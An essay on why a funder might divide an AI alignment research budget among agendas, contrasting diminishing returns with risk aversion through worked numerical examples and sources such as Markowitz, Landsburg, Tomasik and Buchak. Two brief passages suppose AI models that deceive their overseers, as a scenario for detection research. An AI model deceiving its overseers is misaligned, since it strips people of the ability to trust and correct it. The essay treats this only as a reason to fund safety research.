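# Diminishing Returns and Risk Aversion as Separate Reasons to Spread Alignment Research Funding

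## Two reasons to split a research budget

AI alignment research is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems act as their designers and users intend. Foundations, governments and AI companies fund it, and researchers take several approaches. Some try to understand what happens inside a model (interpretability), while others look for ways for people to supervise systems that know more than they do (scalable oversight). Each of these is an *agenda*, a line of research with its own methods and aims that a funder can support.

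A funder with a fixed budget usually splits it among several agendas. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares ways of giving to charity, notes that most philanthropic actors support a variety of charities and causes. In the guide to its Portfolio Builder, an online tool for working out such a mix, it names two things that matter when combining options rather than judging each alone. One is the cost curve of each option, meaning how much good each level of funding does. If the best option becomes less effective as it receives more money, the next dollar may do more good elsewhere. The other is the giver's attitude to risk, since a mix of options can have a narrower spread of outcomes than any one of them. Either is enough on its own to produce a split.

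### Why a funder might not split at all

The *expected value* of a grant is the average of its possible results, each weighted by its probability. An agenda with a 10% chance of producing 50 units of progress, and otherwise nothing, has an expected value of 5 units. Alignment progress can't actually be measured in units, so "units" here stands for whatever the funder values. A *risk-neutral* funder ranks options by expected value alone, and so values this agenda the same as one that yields 5 units for certain.

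The *marginal return* is the extra output from the next dollar. Returns are linear when the marginal return is constant. Suppose agenda A yields 1.3 units on average for every $1m and agenda B yields 1.0, at any scale. Each $1m moved from B to A then adds 0.3 units on average, so average output is highest when A gets the whole budget. Giving one agenda the whole budget is called a *corner allocation*.

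The economist Harry Markowitz gave the general argument for shares and bonds in *Portfolio Selection* (1952). The expected return on a portfolio is the average of the expected returns on its securities, weighted by the fraction of the portfolio in each, so it cannot exceed the highest of them. An investor who wants only the highest expected return therefore puts everything into the security that offers it, however risky that security is. If several tie for best, any mixture of them does equally well.

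Markowitz rejected the rule for this reason. He wrote that diversification is both observed and sensible, so a rule that never favours it must be wrong as description and as advice. But the rule can favour diversification if returns depend on the investor's own portfolio, and Markowitz states in a footnote that his result assumes they do not. That assumption is harmless for someone buying a few shares, but much less so for a foundation that supplies a large part of an agenda's income, because its own grants can use up the best opportunities.

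### One budget, two routes to the same split

Economists call production *concave*, or say it has *diminishing returns*, when each additional dollar adds less output than the one before. For example, a research agenda might have three outstanding researchers who need salaries. The first million dollars hires them, the second hires people who are good but not outstanding, and by the fifth the money goes to projects that researchers in the field would have ranked lower.

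A funder splits $10m, giving $x million to A and $y million to B. In the version of the example without risk, A yields 2√x units of progress and B yields √y. Both have diminishing returns, since quadrupling the funding for either only doubles its progress. A produces twice as much progress as B for the same funding.

The best split is the one where the next dollar adds the same return in A as in B, since otherwise the funder could gain by moving money. The marginal return is the slope of the curve, which is 1/√x for A and 1/(2√y) for B. Setting the two equal gives √x = 2√y, so x = 4y, and a $10m budget divides into $8m for A and $2m for B. For any pair of curves a√x and b√y, A's share is a²/(a² + b²), here 4/5. The $8m/$2m split yields 7.07 units, against 6.32 if A gets everything.

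In the risky version, returns are linear again, averaging 1.3 units per $1m for A and 1.0 for B, but the results of both are uncertain. *Variance* measures the spread of results as their average squared distance from the mean. An agenda with equal chances of yielding 0 or 10 units has a mean of 5. Both results are 5 away from the mean, so the variance is 25, and the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, is 5. A and B each have a standard deviation of 1 unit for every $1m they receive. Grants of $x million to A and $y million to B therefore have standard deviations of x and y, and variances of x² and y². The two agendas succeed or fail independently, so the variance of the total is x² + y².

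This funder is *risk averse*, that is, willing to give up some expected result for a narrower spread. A common way to write down such an attitude is to score each allocation by its mean minus (γ/2) times its variance, where γ (gamma) is a number that grows with the dislike of risk. The textbook section *Mean–variance portfolio (MVP)* describes the two ends of the scale. At zero the investor looks only at the expected return; as the number grows without limit, only the variance counts. With γ = 0.05 the score is

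1.3x + y − 0.025(x² + y²).

Replacing y with 10 − x and collecting terms leaves

7.5 + 0.8x − 0.05x².

The slope of this expression is 0.8 − 0.1x, which reaches zero at x = 8, so the best split is again $8m for A and $2m for B.

| $m to A / B | Certain version: progress | Risky version: mean | Risky version: variance | Risky version: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 0 | 6.32 | 13.0 | 100 | 10.50 |
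| 8 / 2 | 7.07 | 12.4 | 68 | 10.70 |
| 5 / 5 | 6.71 | 11.5 | 50 | 10.25 |
| 0 / 10 | 3.16 | 10.0 | 100 | 7.50 |

Progress in the certain version and score in the risky version both peak when B gets $2m, but for different reasons. In the certain version, giving B $2m raises total progress. In the risky version, it lowers expected progress from 13.0 to 12.4 units but also lowers the standard deviation from 10 to about 8.2. A funder with γ = 0 would see no benefit in the lower standard deviation and would give B nothing.

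The risky version assumes that the standard deviation grows in proportion to the grant, which means that all the projects within an agenda succeed or fail together. If A's and B's projects were all independent, the variance would grow in proportion to x, not x². Every way of dividing the $10m would then carry the same variance, and a risk-averse funder would have no reason to give B anything. Markowitz similarly noted that sixty railway securities do not make a well-diversified portfolio, because firms in one industry tend to do badly at the same time. The risk argument for splitting a research budget therefore requires project outcomes to be more correlated within an agenda than across agendas.

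### The money curve and the satisfaction curve

In the certain version, the curve relating money to results flattens. In the risky version, that curve is straight and the curve relating results to satisfaction flattens instead, although the mean-minus-variance rule does not show this explicitly.

Rao's Stanford lecture slides, *Understanding Risk-Aversion through Utility Theory* (2020), explain risk aversion entirely through the satisfaction curve. His first example is a coin toss that pays $100 for heads and nothing for tails. Asked what they would pay to play, people say $50, think a bit, and then say a little less. Rao attributes this to satisfaction growing more slowly than the payoff. The mathematics rests on *Jensen's inequality*, a result from 1906. On a curve that flattens as it rises, the average of the heights at several points is lower than the height at the average point.

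Suppose a person's satisfaction is the square root of the result. An even chance of 0 or 100 units gives an average satisfaction of 5, while a sure 50 units gives about 7.1. The person therefore prefers the sure 50 units, even though the gamble has the same average result. They would trade the gamble for any certain result above 25 units, so 25 units is the gamble's *certainty equivalent*. If satisfaction rose in a straight line with the result, the gamble and the sure 50 units would give the same average satisfaction, so a straight satisfaction curve is the same thing as risk neutrality.

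Rao also derives the mean-minus-variance rule. If results follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) and the person's aversion to a gamble of a given size doesn't depend on how well things are already going, the certainty equivalent is exactly the mean minus half the aversion coefficient times the variance. Under those conditions, the score of 10.70 in the table is an amount of progress, and the funder would accept 10.7 units for certain in place of the gamble that the $8m and $2m buy.

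Jensen's inequality holds for any concave curve, however, including the money curve, so it is easy to mistake one reason for the other. Suppose a funder of agenda A can have either $5m for certain or a coin toss between $10m and nothing. On the curve 2√x, the sure $5m produces 4.47 units of progress, while the toss produces 3.16 on average. A risk-neutral funder takes the $5m because it produces more expected progress, though the choice can look like risk aversion. *Risk aversion and investment for altruists*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar point about donors who invest money before giving it away. It argues that how risk averse they should be depends on how quickly the quality of the marginal gift declines as total giving grows. Tomasik (2013) thinks that donors often miss the difference. People are careful with their own money because meeting basic needs matters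 more than a long shot at a second mansion, and they usually carry this habit over to charity. He believes it is out of place for large charities that can absorb a lot of money.

Only the satisfaction curve, then, describes an attitude to risk. The money curve describes researchers and projects, so two funders with opposite attitudes to risk should be able to agree on it if they have the same evidence. A funder can't learn from data about an agenda how curved its own satisfaction curve should be, though there are arguments for some shapes over others.

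Rethink Priorities' tool treats diminishing returns and risk aversion separately. Users pick a cost curve for each cause, then a decision theory. In one of its worked examples, the user is pessimistic about the chances of projects that aim to prevent human extinction and similar catastrophes, but thinks success would be enormously valuable. Maximising expected value sends the whole budget to those projects. With the same inputs and "a bit of risk aversion", the tool recommends dividing the money between global health and animal welfare and giving those projects nothing. The size of this change depends on the user's inputs, but the cost curves were the same in both cases.

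### Other attitudes that favour a split

A funder can be averse to different kinds of risk. In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) distinguish aversion to risk about how good the world turns out to be from *difference-making risk aversion*, which concerns the effect of one's own giving. They describe a donor, Mustafa, who has $1,000 to give to either or both of two charities. He thinks one is slightly better on average, but that each has a 50% chance of doing no good at all. If he backs one, he has a 50% chance of achieving nothing; if he splits the money, that chance falls to perhaps 25%. Splitting appeals to him if he dislikes the thought that his own money did nothing. They argue that aversion to risk about the world as a whole gives him no similar reason to split it. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Greaves said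 that someone who wants to be sure of having made a difference should avoid work on extinction risk, because one person's contribution is extremely unlikely to decide the outcome.

The risky version of the $10m example counts only the progress from the funder's own grants, so its funder is most naturally seen as averse to risk about the difference those grants make. A funder averse to risk about the world would also have to consider how the grants' results correlate with everything else that might happen.

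*Ambiguity aversion* is a dislike of options whose probabilities are unknown. Greaves and colleagues illustrate it with two urns of 100 balls, one holding 50 red and 50 black, the other holding red and black in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the urn with the known mixture, whichever colour wins the prize. No single estimate of the unknown urn can justify that, because red and black cannot both be less than 50% likely. An ambiguity-averse funder might prefer an agenda with a long record to a new one whose prospects nobody can quantify, or might spread money over several new ones to hedge.

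How agendas combine also matters. Two agendas are *substitutes* if one success is enough, as when either of two methods would reliably detect a model that deceives its overseers. They are *complements* if both must succeed, as when one agenda is needed to detect the deception and another to remove it. If each agenda has an independent 50% chance of success, the funder gets what it needs 75% of the time from a pair of substitutes and 25% of the time from a pair of complements. This difference affects expected results whatever the funder's attitude to risk.

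### What an $8m and $2m split leaves open

Real funders may have more than one of these reasons at once, which makes any single allocation hard to interpret. Agricultural economists have met the same problem with farms and firms. Chavas and Barham (2007), in *On the Microeconomics of Diversification under Uncertainty and Learning*, found that economists had studied production reasons and risk reasons for diversifying at length but, as far as they knew, had never put them in one model. Their production reason is economies of scope, the savings from making several things together, not diminishing returns, but their concern still applies here. When both kinds of reason apply, they can reinforce each other or work against each other, and an analyst who looks at only one will get the decision wrong. Chavas and Barham also consider learning, and conjecture that it often favours specialising.

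Two questions remain for alignment research. The first is which reasons for splitting a budget still apply to a funder who cares only about expected results. In the example, only diminishing returns does, but with real agendas it is uncertain which will work, and their successes may substitute for or depend on each other. The second is how an outsider, or the funder, can tell which reason explains an existing allocation, such as grants of $8m and $2m. The answer matters when circumstances change, because a funder who split the budget to get better returns should respond to different news from one who split it to reduce risk.

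## The risk-neutral view that only diminishing returns justify a split

A risk-neutral funder moves money from one agenda to another only when the next dollar would do more good there. As long as one agenda remains the best use of the next dollar, every dollar should go to it. The economist Steven Landsburg (1997) made this case to ordinary donors in *Giving your all*, an essay in Slate. He argued that anyone who cares about the people a charity helps should choose the worthiest charity and give it everything.

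Suppose a donor gives $100 to CARE, an aid charity, rather than the American Cancer Society, because they judge that CARE will do more good with it. CARE can use the next $100 about as well, so the same judgment applies. Doubt about the judgment doesn't justify a split, since the donor's best guess is the same both times. Landsburg contrasted this with investing, where buying some Microsoft shares can largely fix one person's lack of technology shares, after which it makes sense to buy something else. No ordinary gift makes much difference to child hunger as a whole. He also asked donors to imagine that someone else has just given CARE $100. Few would respond by switching to cancer research. But if CARE is still the best choice after another person's $100, it must also be the best choice after the donor's own.

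*On giving to charity*, a reply to the essay, objects that Landsburg treats the donor's total giving as fixed. The objection has some force for households, which might give more if they can support several causes they like, but much less for a foundation that has already set aside $10m for alignment research and only has to decide where the money goes.

### Why a small gift should go to one place

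*The one charity theorem*, an informal mathematical note, gives a proof in a few lines. A donor has a small sum to divide, and gives $a to agenda A and $b to agenda B. Let u stand for whatever the donor wants to maximise. It depends on how well the agendas perform, and their performance depends on how much money they get. The proof assumes that both relationships are smooth, meaning that they have no jumps or sharp corners. A smooth curve looks like a straight line from close up, so for small gifts

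u(a, b) ≈ u(0, 0) + s₁a + s₂b,

where s₁ is the value of the next dollar to A and s₂ the value of the next dollar to B. If s₁ is larger, each dollar moved from B to A raises the total, and the whole gift should go to A. A split does equally well only if the two slopes are exactly equal, which would be a remarkable coincidence.

The running example shows how good the approximation is. A yields 2√x units of progress from $x million and B yields √y from $y million. If other funders have already given $5m to each, the marginal return is 0.447 units per $1m in A and 0.224 in B. A donor with $10,000 should give it all to A, since A's marginal return falls by only 0.1% by the last dollar. B wouldn't become the better choice until A had received $20m in total.

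If others have given B $2m, this donor should split the $10,000 only when others' gifts to A fall in the very narrow range between $7.99m and $8.04m. Below that range, all of it should go to A, and above it, all of it should go to B. Within the range, the choice hardly matters because the next dollar does almost the same good in either agenda.

Uncertainty about the agendas doesn't change the result, because the slope of an uncertain agenda is its average yield. Giving What We Can's *Should you only donate to one charity* compares the choice to one between two lottery tickets, one that wins 60% of the time and one that wins 50%. If the draws are independent, the second ticket wins while the first loses 20% of the time, and the reverse happens 30% of the time, so the donor should put all the money on the first ticket.

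The proof also covers donors who are risk averse about total results, because u doesn't have to be a simple sum of progress. It could be a satisfaction curve that flattens as results improve, and that curve is also nearly straight over a small enough range.

The risky version of the example scored an allocation as 1.3x + y − 0.025(x² + y²). Let x and y now be the money each agenda receives from all funders, so that the score reflects aversion to uncertainty about the whole field's progress. The value of the next $1m is then 1.3 − 0.05x in A and 1 − 0.05y in B. If other funders have given $5m to each, these values are 1.05 and 0.75, and a small donor picks A. If they have given $9m to A and $1m to B, the values are 0.85 and 0.95, and the donor picks B, even though A yields more on average. Risk aversion can therefore change which agenda the donor picks, but a $10,000 gift changes either value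 by at most 0.0005, so the donor still gives the whole sum to one agenda.

Giving What We Can reaches the same position without algebra. It argues that the world as a whole should try many approaches to its problems, since some will fail. An individual donor should therefore count a charity's contribution to that variety when judging how good the charity is, and then give everything to the best one.

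For a small donor, the proof removes both reasons for splitting. Diminishing returns set in too slowly to matter, and risk aversion about the total affects which agenda ranks first but not how many agendas get money.

The risk-neutral argument does not remove reasons to split that concern the gift itself. Mustafa, the donor with $1,000 in the example from Greaves and colleagues, dislikes the thought that his own money might achieve nothing. His satisfaction curve bends between zero and what $1,000 can achieve, so it isn't close to a straight line over the range he cares about. In his own version of the proof, Landsburg says that donors who care about the funds each charity ends up with should concentrate their giving, while those who care about how much they personally gave to each probably won't. Landsburg and *The one charity theorem* are both unsympathetic to the second kind of donor,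 but philosophers including Lara Buchak and James Snowden have looked at attitudes to risk more carefully.

### Where the proof stops applying

The straight-line approximation gets worse as a gift grows relative to what the recipient already has. In the original example, the funder who divides $10m between A and B supplies all the money for both agendas. Giving everything to A would leave A's marginal return at 0.316 units per $1m, while B's first $1m would yield 1 unit. The EA Forum wiki entry *Philanthropic diversification* lists this as one of the exceptions to the case for a single charity, along with gifts to very small charities.

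Even a modest gift can fully fund a small recipient's best work. *Dialogue on donation splitting*, a discussion between two people on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of a charity whose best programme needs only another $50,000. Any further money goes to a different and possibly weaker programme, so a donor with $80,000 might do well to split it between charities.

The same logic can still apply to the choice between broader categories of work. *The one charity theorem* accepts that a donor may have good reason to support several small microfinance schemes, but suggests that it may not be rational to support both microfinance and another kind of charity. In alignment research, a donor might split $500,000 between ten interpretability projects that can each use only $50,000, and still fund only one agenda, giving nothing to scalable oversight.

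Thresholds break the smoothness assumption only if the donor can predict where they lie. Suppose two projects each need exactly $10,000 more before they can start, and a donor has $20,000. Each should get half, since any money beyond the first $10,000 adds nothing. Usually, though, the donor doesn't know how much other people will give. Say a project needs $500,000, and the donor thinks the others' total is equally likely to be any amount from nothing to $1m. A gift of $10,000 then has a 1% chance of making the difference, and $20,000 has a 2% chance. Each dollar adds the same chance, so the donor's expected returns are linear despite the threshold. The note makes the same point about Kickstarter, where a project gets its money only if pledges reach a target. A foundation that talks regularly to its grantees, however, may know exactly how much each one is short.

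The remaining exception involves many donors who act at once. In the *Dialogue on donation splitting*, 1,000 donors each have $1,000. They agree that charity A is better than charity B, but that A can't use the whole $1m well, and that the best division would be $700,000 for A and $300,000 for B. If each donor follows the proof and gives to the better charity, A gets everything. One of the speakers proposes that each donor give $700 to A and $300 to B. The donors could also take turns, each giving to whichever charity needs the next dollar more, but this works only if everyone can see running totals.

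A third possibility is for each donor to choose one charity at random, with a 70% chance of picking A. With 1,000 donors, the total for A would nearly always land within $45,000 of the target. *Diversity In Giving* (2011), a blog post about the same problem, is unenthusiastic about both splitting and choosing at random. Processing each extra gift takes staff time worth a noticeable share of a $20 donation. The post favors leaving the division to an intermediary that can see all the money, either a charity evaluator that passes donations on or a large charity that runs many projects.

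How much this problem matters depends on how alike the donors are and whether they can react to one another. In the dialogue, the speaker who had proposed splitting came to think that similarity between donors was a smaller problem than it had first seemed, while the other came to find it quite plausible that donors should split more. The second speaker still defended giving 100% to a second-choice fund if the donor expects everyone else to fill the first choice, but if all donors reason this way, the first choice is underfunded. A commenter added that donors don't all decide at once, so large funders can wait until February, ask organisations what they received over the winter, and fill the gaps.

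In all of these cases the reason to split is still diminishing returns. The 1,000 donors have the same problem as a single foundation with $1m, except that nobody decides how the total is divided.

### What large funders can absorb, and how careful they should be with money

Tomasik thinks donors carry too much caution over from their personal finances. He says they should be roughly risk neutral and should not diversify when giving to large charities that can keep expanding, but that the opposite holds for small start-ups. One of his examples of a large charity is Vegan Outreach, which hands out leaflets about animals and had a budget of about $1m. He expected a few hundred thousand dollars more to do nearly as much good per dollar as its existing budget. Returns still fall a little, since the group visits the best schools and hires the most dedicated people first.

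Returns fall much faster at a start-up. The first grant determines whether the project exists, and the first few employees may be far better than anyone it could hire later. A research project may also answer its most important questions early. A sudden gift of several million dollars wouldn't help much, because a new organisation can't grow that quickly. A young alignment agenda with a handful of research groups is more like these start-ups than like Vegan Outreach. Tomasik also thinks a large donor should back several small projects to learn which ones work, which is a reason to split funding even without diminishing returns.

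Returns to money can also diminish across a whole field. Tomasik guessed that receiving $1bn would be worth at most about 300 to 500 times as much as receiving $1m, not 1,000 times. He had needed years to find a few charities he considered exceptional, and with $1bn he would have to find hundreds, or pay staff whose judgment would differ from his. On the square-root curves of the running example, $1bn would be worth only about 32 times as much as $1m, so returns diminish much faster there than in his guess.

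In the earlier coin toss between $10m and nothing, diminishing returns led even a risk-neutral funder to prefer a sure $5m. The same caution applies to a funder's whole endowment. Dividing a budget of $M million in the best way, four parts to A and one to B, yields

2√(4M/5) + √(M/5) = √(5M).

A budget of $10m yields √50, or 7.07 units of progress, as before. Now suppose the funder can hold a risky investment that has equal chances of being worth $20m or nothing. It yields 10 units half the time and none otherwise, for an average of 5. A certain $5m also yields √25, or 5 units, so the funder should sell the investment for anything above $5m, even though it is worth $10m on average.

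This funder is risk averse about money and risk neutral about research. A foundation that keeps its endowment in safe assets while funding long-shot projects may therefore be consistent. How risk averse the funder is about money depends on the returns curve. If returns followed a smooth power curve matching Tomasik's guess, the same coin flip would be worth between $8.6m and $9.3m, so this funder would need much less caution.

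Tomasik applies the idea to two altruists who are each about to join a start-up, with a 3% chance of earning $10m to give away. He thinks they should normally join different ones. If they join the same company, they have a 3% chance of earning $20m between them and otherwise earn nothing. If they join separate companies that succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is nearly 6%. The expected amount of money is $600,000 either way. On the running example's curve, though, joining separate companies yields 0.42 units of expected progress, while joining the same one yields 0.30.

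### Small investors in a shared market

Paul Christiano argued in 2013 that even a small funder has to take other funders into account when deciding how much risk to take. The proof about small gifts seems to imply that a funder providing only 1% of an agenda's money could invest as boldly as it liked, because its own gains and losses barely move the agenda along the curve. But, as Tomasik summarises Christiano's point, charitable giving rises and falls with overall wealth, so charities tend to have plenty of money when the stock market does well and too little when it does badly. Tomasik cites figures for 2008–2009, when the market fell by 38%, donations to Yale fell by 28% and individual donations to MIT fell by 32%. A small funder whose portfolio follows the market therefore has the most to give when other funders do too, which is when its gifts matter least.

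Suppose an alignment field has $10m, all in shares, and the market is equally likely to rise or fall by half, leaving the field with $15m or $5m. On the √(5M) curve, the next $1m is worth 0.29 units in the first case and 0.50 in the second. A small funder with $100,000 can hold the same shares or keep the money in cash. The shares give it $150,000 when money is worth less and $50,000 when money is worth more. The cash stays at $100,000 and buys about 15% more expected progress than the shares. The funder should prefer the shares only if they gain about 13% on average.

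This problem disappears if the funder's gamble is unrelated to the market. A private bet that is equally likely to turn the $100,000 into $150,000 or $50,000 does as much good on average as the cash. Risk matters for a small funder when its money runs out at the same time as everyone else's.

Tomasik doubts that the effect is large. He expects the value of a charity's next dollar to fall much more slowly than the value of an individual's next dollar, and concludes that altruists should still be far closer to risk neutral than most investors. That is plausible for a charity like Vegan Outreach, but returns to philanthropy don't always fall so slowly. Individuals are cautious because losing everything hurts more than doubling their wealth helps, and a small field that depends on a few rich supporters could be in much the same position.

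Returns can also fall more steeply than a square root. Suppose that a problem starts with a fixed chance of ending in disaster, and that each $1m spent removes a tenth of whatever chance remains. The first $1m removes 10% of the original danger, the second 9%, and the eleventh about 3.5%. After $40m, almost none of the danger is left. On this curve, an even chance of $40m or nothing has an average value of $20m but is worth only a sure $6.4m, compared with $10m on the square-root curve. For an even chance of $1m or nothing, this curve is close to a straight line, so the funder would hardly need any caution. So on this curve, the richer a funder is, the larger the share of average value it should give up to avoid gambling its whole endowment.

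Having more agendas to fund has the opposite effect. If a third agenda, C, can absorb any amount of money at a constant 0.3 units per $1m, the funder gives to A and B until their marginal returns fall to 0.3, which happens when A has $11.1m and B has $2.8m. Every dollar after the first $13.9m goes to C and does the same amount of good. A funder with $50m could stake $30m on a fair bet without reducing the good it does on average. How cautiously a large foundation should invest therefore depends less on A and B than on whether something like C exists. In alignment research, that might be an agenda that can turn computing power into results without many more skilled people, but whether any such agenda exists is an open question.

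### When returns rise before they fall

Returns to funding an agenda can rise at first and only later diminish, though we have assumed so far that the first dollar does the most good. A lone researcher may struggle without colleagues to catch mistakes and share tools, and an agenda may need software and a trained team before it can produce anything. A half-finished safety method may also be useless.

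Suppose that A and B each need $3m before they produce anything. After that they behave as before, so A yields 2√(x − 3) and B yields √(y − 3). Before any progress happens, funding both costs $6m and funding A alone costs $3m.

| Budget ($m) | Progress if A gets everything | Best grants if both are funded ($m to A / B) | Progress if both are funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.29 | 6.2 / 3.8 | 4.47 |
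| 14 | 6.63 | 9.4 / 4.6 | 6.32 |
| 18 | 7.75 | 12.6 / 5.4 | 7.75 |
| 30 | 10.39 | 22.2 / 7.8 | 10.95 |

With start-up costs, the funder should give all $10m to A, instead of the $8m to A and $2m to B that was best without them. Funding A alone and funding both do equally well at $18m, and above that the funder should fund both, so B's grant jumps from nothing to $5.4m as the budget passes $18m. A small exploratory grant to B is the worst choice in this model, because it pays part of the start-up cost and gets nothing for it.

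Rising returns also reverse the advice on whether a risk-neutral funder should gamble with its money. A funder with exactly $3m can cover only A's start-up cost, so it gets no progress. If it stakes the $3m on a fair coin flip for $6m, it gets 3.46 units of progress half the time, or 1.73 on average. It should therefore take the gamble, whereas in the original example it should protect its $10m endowment.

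Other funders partly determine how often real agendas are in this position. If one has already paid for B's team and tools, a new funder doesn't have to spend the $3m, and B's next dollar may be its most productive. The rising part of the curve matters most for a funder who would have to start an agenda alone.

If only finished work helps, the case for splitting depends on what the funder knows about the cost of finishing. Suppose that two projects are worth the same, that each is worth nothing until complete, and that each costs somewhere between $4m and $12m, with every amount equally likely. A funder with $10m can give it all to one project and have a 75% chance of finishing it. If it gives $5m to each, each has a 12.5% chance, so the funder can expect to finish only a quarter of a project on average and should give all the money to one project instead.

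Now suppose the funder knows only that each project will cost between $100,000 and $100m, and thinks the cost is equally likely to be $100,000 to $1m, $1m to $10m, or $10m to $100m. Giving the whole $10m to one project finishes it with a probability of 67%. Giving $5m to each finishes each with a probability of 57%, which makes 1.13 finished projects on average. Splitting now does much better, even though unfinished work is still worthless. The first few million dollars are enough if the project turns out to be cheap, and later money only helps if it turns out to be expensive. Returns therefore diminish here too, because the funder doesn't know the cost.

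So thresholds favour funding a single agenda when the budget is small and the funder knows roughly how much it takes to cross them. A foundation completing a well-understood engineering project may be in that position, but one funding early research on open questions usually can't estimate the cost of an answer even to within a factor of ten.

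## The view that a funder should spread its bets to reduce risk

Some AI safety researchers argue that a field should spread its resources across several approaches, even though each person in it should back the one they think best. Nobody can master everything, and there are many researchers, so each may do best by specialising in the option with the highest expected value. But if the whole field puts its resources into one option and that option doesn't pay off, it has no other approach to turn to. They add that investors have long held portfolios for this reason.

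Their main example is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Early safety researchers thought it was the most promising route to general AI and devoted a very large share of their effort to it. Few of them worked on deep learning, the training of large neural networks, which most machine-learning researchers were pursuing and which now seems at least as promising. The safety researchers concentrated on reinforcement learning without being told to, because each chose the area that seemed most important and their judgments were similar.

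### The comparison with finance

Critics within the field reply that the comparison with finance is mistaken. It generally makes sense for investors to give up some expected return to reduce variance. Alignment researchers want the lowest possible probability of catastrophe, so in the critics' view they should look for the largest expected reduction in that probability and ignore variance. Where people go should then depend on how well each person suits each agenda and how returns change as more people join it. Returns probably rise at first, and it is unclear when they start to fall in a field this small. If alignment work helps only once it is fully mature, the field might even be right to put everything into the path most likely to lead to general AI. The critics still lean towards a varied portfolio, but their reason is what the field would learn from it, not lower risk.

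Several of the arguments for diversifying don't depend on risk aversion. Advocates say that a neglected problem becomes more expensive to fix the longer people leave it, and that many safety factors multiply together. Both are claims about how money and effort turn into results. Advocates also expect a few grants to produce most of the impact and want funders to seek out such long shots, which someone who only wanted low variance would avoid. The remaining argument, that a field shouldn't run a high risk of total failure even if doing so would produce more on average, does depend on risk aversion.

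By 2026, funding for AI safety was growing quickly, and a newer version of the argument again drew on portfolio theory. It holds that as money becomes plentiful, the main danger shifts from funding the wrong things to missing good work that doesn't fit the funder's usual way of judging proposals. Its supporters want funders to make many small, weakly correlated bets and scale up whichever do well. They would favour an approach that works across the widest range of plausible futures, even if its median return is lower. This doesn't necessarily reduce the expected return, since an option with a lower median can have a higher average.

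The emphasis on weak correlation is sound. Suppose that n agendas are equally good, and that any of them would have a standard deviation of σ if it received the whole budget. If returns are linear and each agenda gets an equal share, the standard deviation of the total is

σ√(1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ),

where ρ (rho) is the correlation between the results of any two agendas. Ten independent agendas bring the standard deviation down to 32% of σ. If ρ is 0.5, ten agendas bring it down only to 74%, and a hundred leave slightly more spread than two independent ones would. A funder with twenty grants to groups that share an assumption about how advanced AI will be built may therefore have less protection than the number suggests.

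### Giving more weight to the worse results

In their reply, the critics assume that a funder should care only about the average. Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, defends a different rule for someone who wants only to do the most good. Her example is a trip to the beach, worth 2 if the weather is cold (probability 0.2), 3 if it is warm (0.4) and 6 if it is hot (0.4), for an average of 4. Another way to reach 4 is to start with the worst result and add the possible improvements: 2 for certain, another 1 with probability 0.8 and another 3 with probability 0.4.

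*Risk-weighted expected utility* keeps this second calculation but replaces each probability p with a weight r(p). If the possible results from worst to best are x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, the score is

x₁ + r(chance of at least x₂) × (x₂ − x₁) + r(chance of at least x₃) × (x₃ − x₂) + …

The function r must give 0 for an impossible improvement and 1 for a certain one, and it can't fall as the probability rises. If r(p) = p, the score is the ordinary average. If r(p) = p², the weights for the beach trip become 0.64 and 0.16, and the trip is worth 3.12. Improvements that happen only with good luck then count for less than their probability. This score also equals the average of the worse of two independent tries, because the chance that both tries reach a given level is the square of the chance that one does.

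Unlike the satisfaction curve, Buchak's rule allows a person to value every unit of progress equally and still prefer a narrower spread.

*Counterfactual Giving*, a philosophy manuscript about donors with uncertain incomes, contains a version of a well-known puzzle that separates diminishing returns from risk aversion. Most people would rather have a 9% chance of retiring with $10m than a 10% chance of retiring with $1m. Now add a 90% chance of $10m to both options. The first becomes a 99% chance of $10m and a 1% chance of nothing, and the second becomes a 90% chance of $10m and a 10% chance of $1m. Most people now prefer the second, which can't leave them with nothing. No satisfaction curve can explain both choices, because the addition raises the average satisfaction of the two options by the same amount. A risk function can explain them if it gives enough extra weight to certainty.

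Suppose a funder has $10m, and agendas A and B each have an independent 50% chance of producing 100 units of progress from the whole budget, and otherwise produce nothing. Returns are linear, so half the money produces half the progress. The expected value is 50 units whether the funder backs one agenda or splits the money equally. With r(p) = p², giving everything to one agenda scores 0.5² × 100 = 25. Splitting the money produces at least 50 units with probability 0.75 and 100 units with probability 0.25, so it scores 0.75² × 50 + 0.25² × 50 = 31.25.

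The advantage of splitting depends heavily on whether the agendas succeed together.

| Chance that both succeed | Correlation | Score if split equally | Score if one gets everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 50 | 25 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 31.25 | 25 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 26 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 25 | 25 |

Buchak points out that charities sometimes depend on opposing claims. Her example is research into Alzheimer's disease or cancer, where different programmes succeed under different accounts of the cause. Similarly, two alignment agendas might rest on opposing predictions about how the first very capable systems will work. A risk-averse funder gains most from splitting its money between agendas like these, as in the top row of the table.

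The funder may split even if one agenda is clearly worse. Suppose B would produce only 80 units if it succeeded. The best division gives B $5.6m and A $4.4m, so that a success in either produces about 44 units. Expected progress falls from 50 units to 44. The funder gives B nothing only if its success would produce less than 67 units. The function p² is therefore quite a strong form of caution. Under it, an even chance of 100 units or nothing is worth 25 units, the same as under the square-root satisfaction curve. A funder with a milder risk function would give up less expected progress.

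Buchak makes a similar case for donors who dislike unknown probabilities, who can gain from splitting when the possible probabilities constrain one another.

### When a risk-averse funder should not split

These calculations assume that only the results of the funder's grants are uncertain. Buchak gives several exceptions for a funder who cares about the total result.

One exception is an agenda that works as insurance, like her example of a vitamin that works against a disease which may or may not be present. In her basic setup, each half of the budget adds 2 units if the charity it goes to, A or B, proves effective and 1 unit if it doesn't. Suppose that each charity has an independent 50% chance of being effective, and that the world is already 3 units worse off whenever A is effective. Giving everything to A, splitting equally and giving everything to B then have the same expected value.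 With r(p) = p², their risk-weighted values are 1.25, 0.875 and 0.5, so a risk-averse donor gives everything to A. Methods for detecting deception by AI models may resemble A, because they help most in worlds where models deceive their overseers, and those worlds are worse to begin with.

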